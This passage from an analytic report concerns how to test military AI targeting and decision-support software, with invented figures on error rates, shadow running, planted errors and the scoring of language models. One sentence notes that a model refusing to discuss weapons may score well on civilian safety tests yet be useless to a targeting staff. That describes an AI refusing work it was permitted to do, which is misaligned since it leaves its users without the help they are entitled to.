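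A human baseline should be easier to obtain than it was for cars. Waymo has to estimate how often people would have crashed on the same trips, whereas military testers can give analysts the same pictures they give the model. At five minutes each, 3,000 pictures would take 250 hours. Fewer are often enough, because comparing the rates of common errors takes much less evidence than ruling out a rare one. With 500 pictures, testers could usually detect the difference between a model that errs 5 per cent of the time and analysts who err 10 per cent. The analysts would have to be rested and trained for the task, unlike the planners in the DASH experiments.

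Experience from repeated use is a good way to judge supply and maintenance software, which people use every day and whose errors soon become obvious. It works badly for targeting because some weapons go unused for years, and then a war brings thousands of strikes with uncertain results. A car crash is easy to recognise, but after a strike the building is gone, the two sides disagree about who was in it, and the people assessing the damage belong to the force that chose the target.

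Even honest assessments cover only some of the model's answers. Suppose a model flags 100 buildings, officers strike 60 and investigators confirm that 54 were military. The model was right about 90 per cent of the buildings struck, but nobody knows whether it was right about the other 40, or how many military buildings it missed. The 13,000 targets struck in Iran therefore do not amount to 13,000 trials.

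### Exercises, shadow running and replay

Armed forces can create some of the missing evidence through exercises. The organisers know where every vehicle is, so they can check the system's answers, and an opposing team can try to hide the vehicles. But exercises are expensive, and the opposing team usually has the same equipment and training as the people it is trying to fool.

In shadow mode, a model processes live data alongside the staff, who can't see its answers. Testers later compare its answers with the staff's. If a headquarters assesses 200 possible targets a day for 30 days and the model disagrees with the staff about 5 per cent of them, testers have 300 disagreements to examine. They should also check some agreements, because the staff and the model may make the same mistake, such as relying on an outdated database entry like the one at Minab. If they check 300 of the 5,700 agreements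 at random and find no error, they can rule out a shared error rate above 1 per cent, but as many as 57 bad targets could still remain.

Shadow running is probably the best of these methods for decision-support software, because the data are real and a mistake by the model harms nobody. It also takes up none of the staff's time until investigators question them. But it can't show how the staff would have behaved if they had seen the model's answers.

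Replay tests a system on recordings of past operations. It works well for recognition, because investigators may since have established what a picture showed. It is much weaker for plans, because the record shows only how the enemy responded to what commanders actually did. If a model had advised Grant to take a different route to Vicksburg, no archive could show whether that would have worked. A language model may also have read about a famous campaign during training, so a good plan could come from memory. Lesser-known operations, or exercises with unpublished results, make a fairer test.

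### Testing people and software together

A model's error rate doesn't determine how many errors reach a commander, because staff will catch some and add others. The American think tank CNAS (2025) cautions that technical measures of a system may not correlate directly with how it performs in operations. The 2024 manual requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict what the system will do, including when it leaves the conditions it can handle, and whether they notice unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm.

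The manual also lists confidence between the user and the system as something to evaluate, which is less useful because users should not be confident in a bad system. It also recommends physiological measurements of operators, but these may be disappointing, as Scielzo and Lin's heart-rate data were. A direct measure is how often people reject wrong recommendations and accept correct ones.

The more accurate a model is, the harder it is to measure whether staff catch its errors. If a model is wrong once in 1,000 times, 3,000 trials will contain about three errors, too few to show how often staff catch them. Testers therefore have to plant wrong recommendations, but not too many, because people who see frequent errors become more careful than they would be in normal use. One in 50 might be a reasonable compromise. At that rate, 50 operators who each handle 100 recommendations will see 100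 planted errors in total. If they reject 60, the true share of errors they catch is probably between 50 and 69 per cent.

The planted errors also have to be realistic. Staff will easily reject a hospital labelled as a tank, but may accept a school labelled as the barracks it once was. Some operators should do the same work without the model so that testers can tell whether it helped.

CSET proposes testing the people who use the software as well as the software itself. Operators would study the system, practise with it and, if their work involved lethal decisions, take an examination before their commander qualified them. Units would also need regular certification, using logs of how well the system was working. A one-off test wouldn't be enough, because people leave, skills fade and the enemy adapts while the software stays the same.

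### Scoring language models

Outsiders can compare chatbots on dozens of public benchmarks, but there is no established public benchmark for the software that commanders use to build target lists and compare plans. Buyers therefore have little independent evidence against which to check a supplier's demonstration. If a benchmark were fully public, developers could train on it and enemies could study it. A defence ministry could instead publish the method and some practice cases but keep the scored cases secret, much as the Pentagon's manual treats independent test data.

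In the meantime, some officers are adapting civilian tests. Perry (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, published by Air University Press, suggests treating a language model as a junior lieutenant and judging it on character (ethics, fairness and safety), competence (truthfulness, robustness and privacy) and control (transparency and accountability). He takes most of his measures from the civilian benchmark TrustLLM, weights them for military use and ranks several models. He concludes that none is perfect but some suit military use better than others.

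The headings are sensible, and officers already use similar ones to assess people. The total score is less helpful, because a strength under one heading can hide a weakness under another. In an invented example, character counts for 30 per cent, competence for 50 and control for 20.

| Model | Character | Competence | Control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

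The two models have equal totals, but a planner who needs accurate facts should prefer model B. Neither total shows whether a model is good enough, so minimum scores for each task would be safer than an average. Civilian measures can also be misleading for military work, since a model that refuses to discuss weapons may do well on a public safety test and be useless to a targeting staff.

Perry acknowledges that existing tests measure transparency and accountability poorly, and he recommends developing new scores for both. Rankings like his also go out of date quickly. The publisher accepted the paper in May 2025 and released it in March 2026, so the models he ranked were at least ten months old when most readers first saw their scores. The method will remain useful for longer than the ranking if somebody runs it again on each new model.

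### A test result that a commander can use

A commander needs to know how often a model's flags are right in conditions like hers, what her staff add and what nobody has tested. A figure such as "96 per cent accurate" gives her very little of this. A one-page summary of results for a model that finds rocket launchers might contain the following, using invented numbers.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
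| Version and date | Version 4.2, tested in October |
| Tested conditions | Desert and farmland, by day and at dusk; 4,000 vehicles, 200 of them launchers |
| Not tested | Snow, jammed video |
| Flags from the model alone | 168 of 200 right (84%; plausible range 78–88%) |
| Flags that staff approved after review | 160 of 172 right (93%; 88–96%) |
| Staff working without the model | 120 of 135 identifications right (89%) |
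| Separate trial with launchers under netting, model alone | 33 of 60 flags right (55%; 42–67%) |
| Stop and retest if | The sensor or software changes, or eight of any 20 flags prove wrong |

The commander who requires an 80 per cent chance that a label is right could use reviewed flags in the tested conditions, since the bottom of their range is 88 per cent. She shouldn't act on the model's labels alone, because their range extends below 80 per cent. The model's main benefit is that it helped her staff find 160 launchers instead of 120, with slightly better accuracy. If the enemy starts using netting, she should require confirmation from another source. The test gives her no basis for relying on the model in snow.

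She also has to ask how common launchers are in her area. In the test, one vehicle in 20 was a launcher. Where launchers are rarer, a larger share of the flags will be false. The test office can't know the local figure in advance, but her intelligence staff may be able to estimate it, and they should adjust the test result for it before she sees it.
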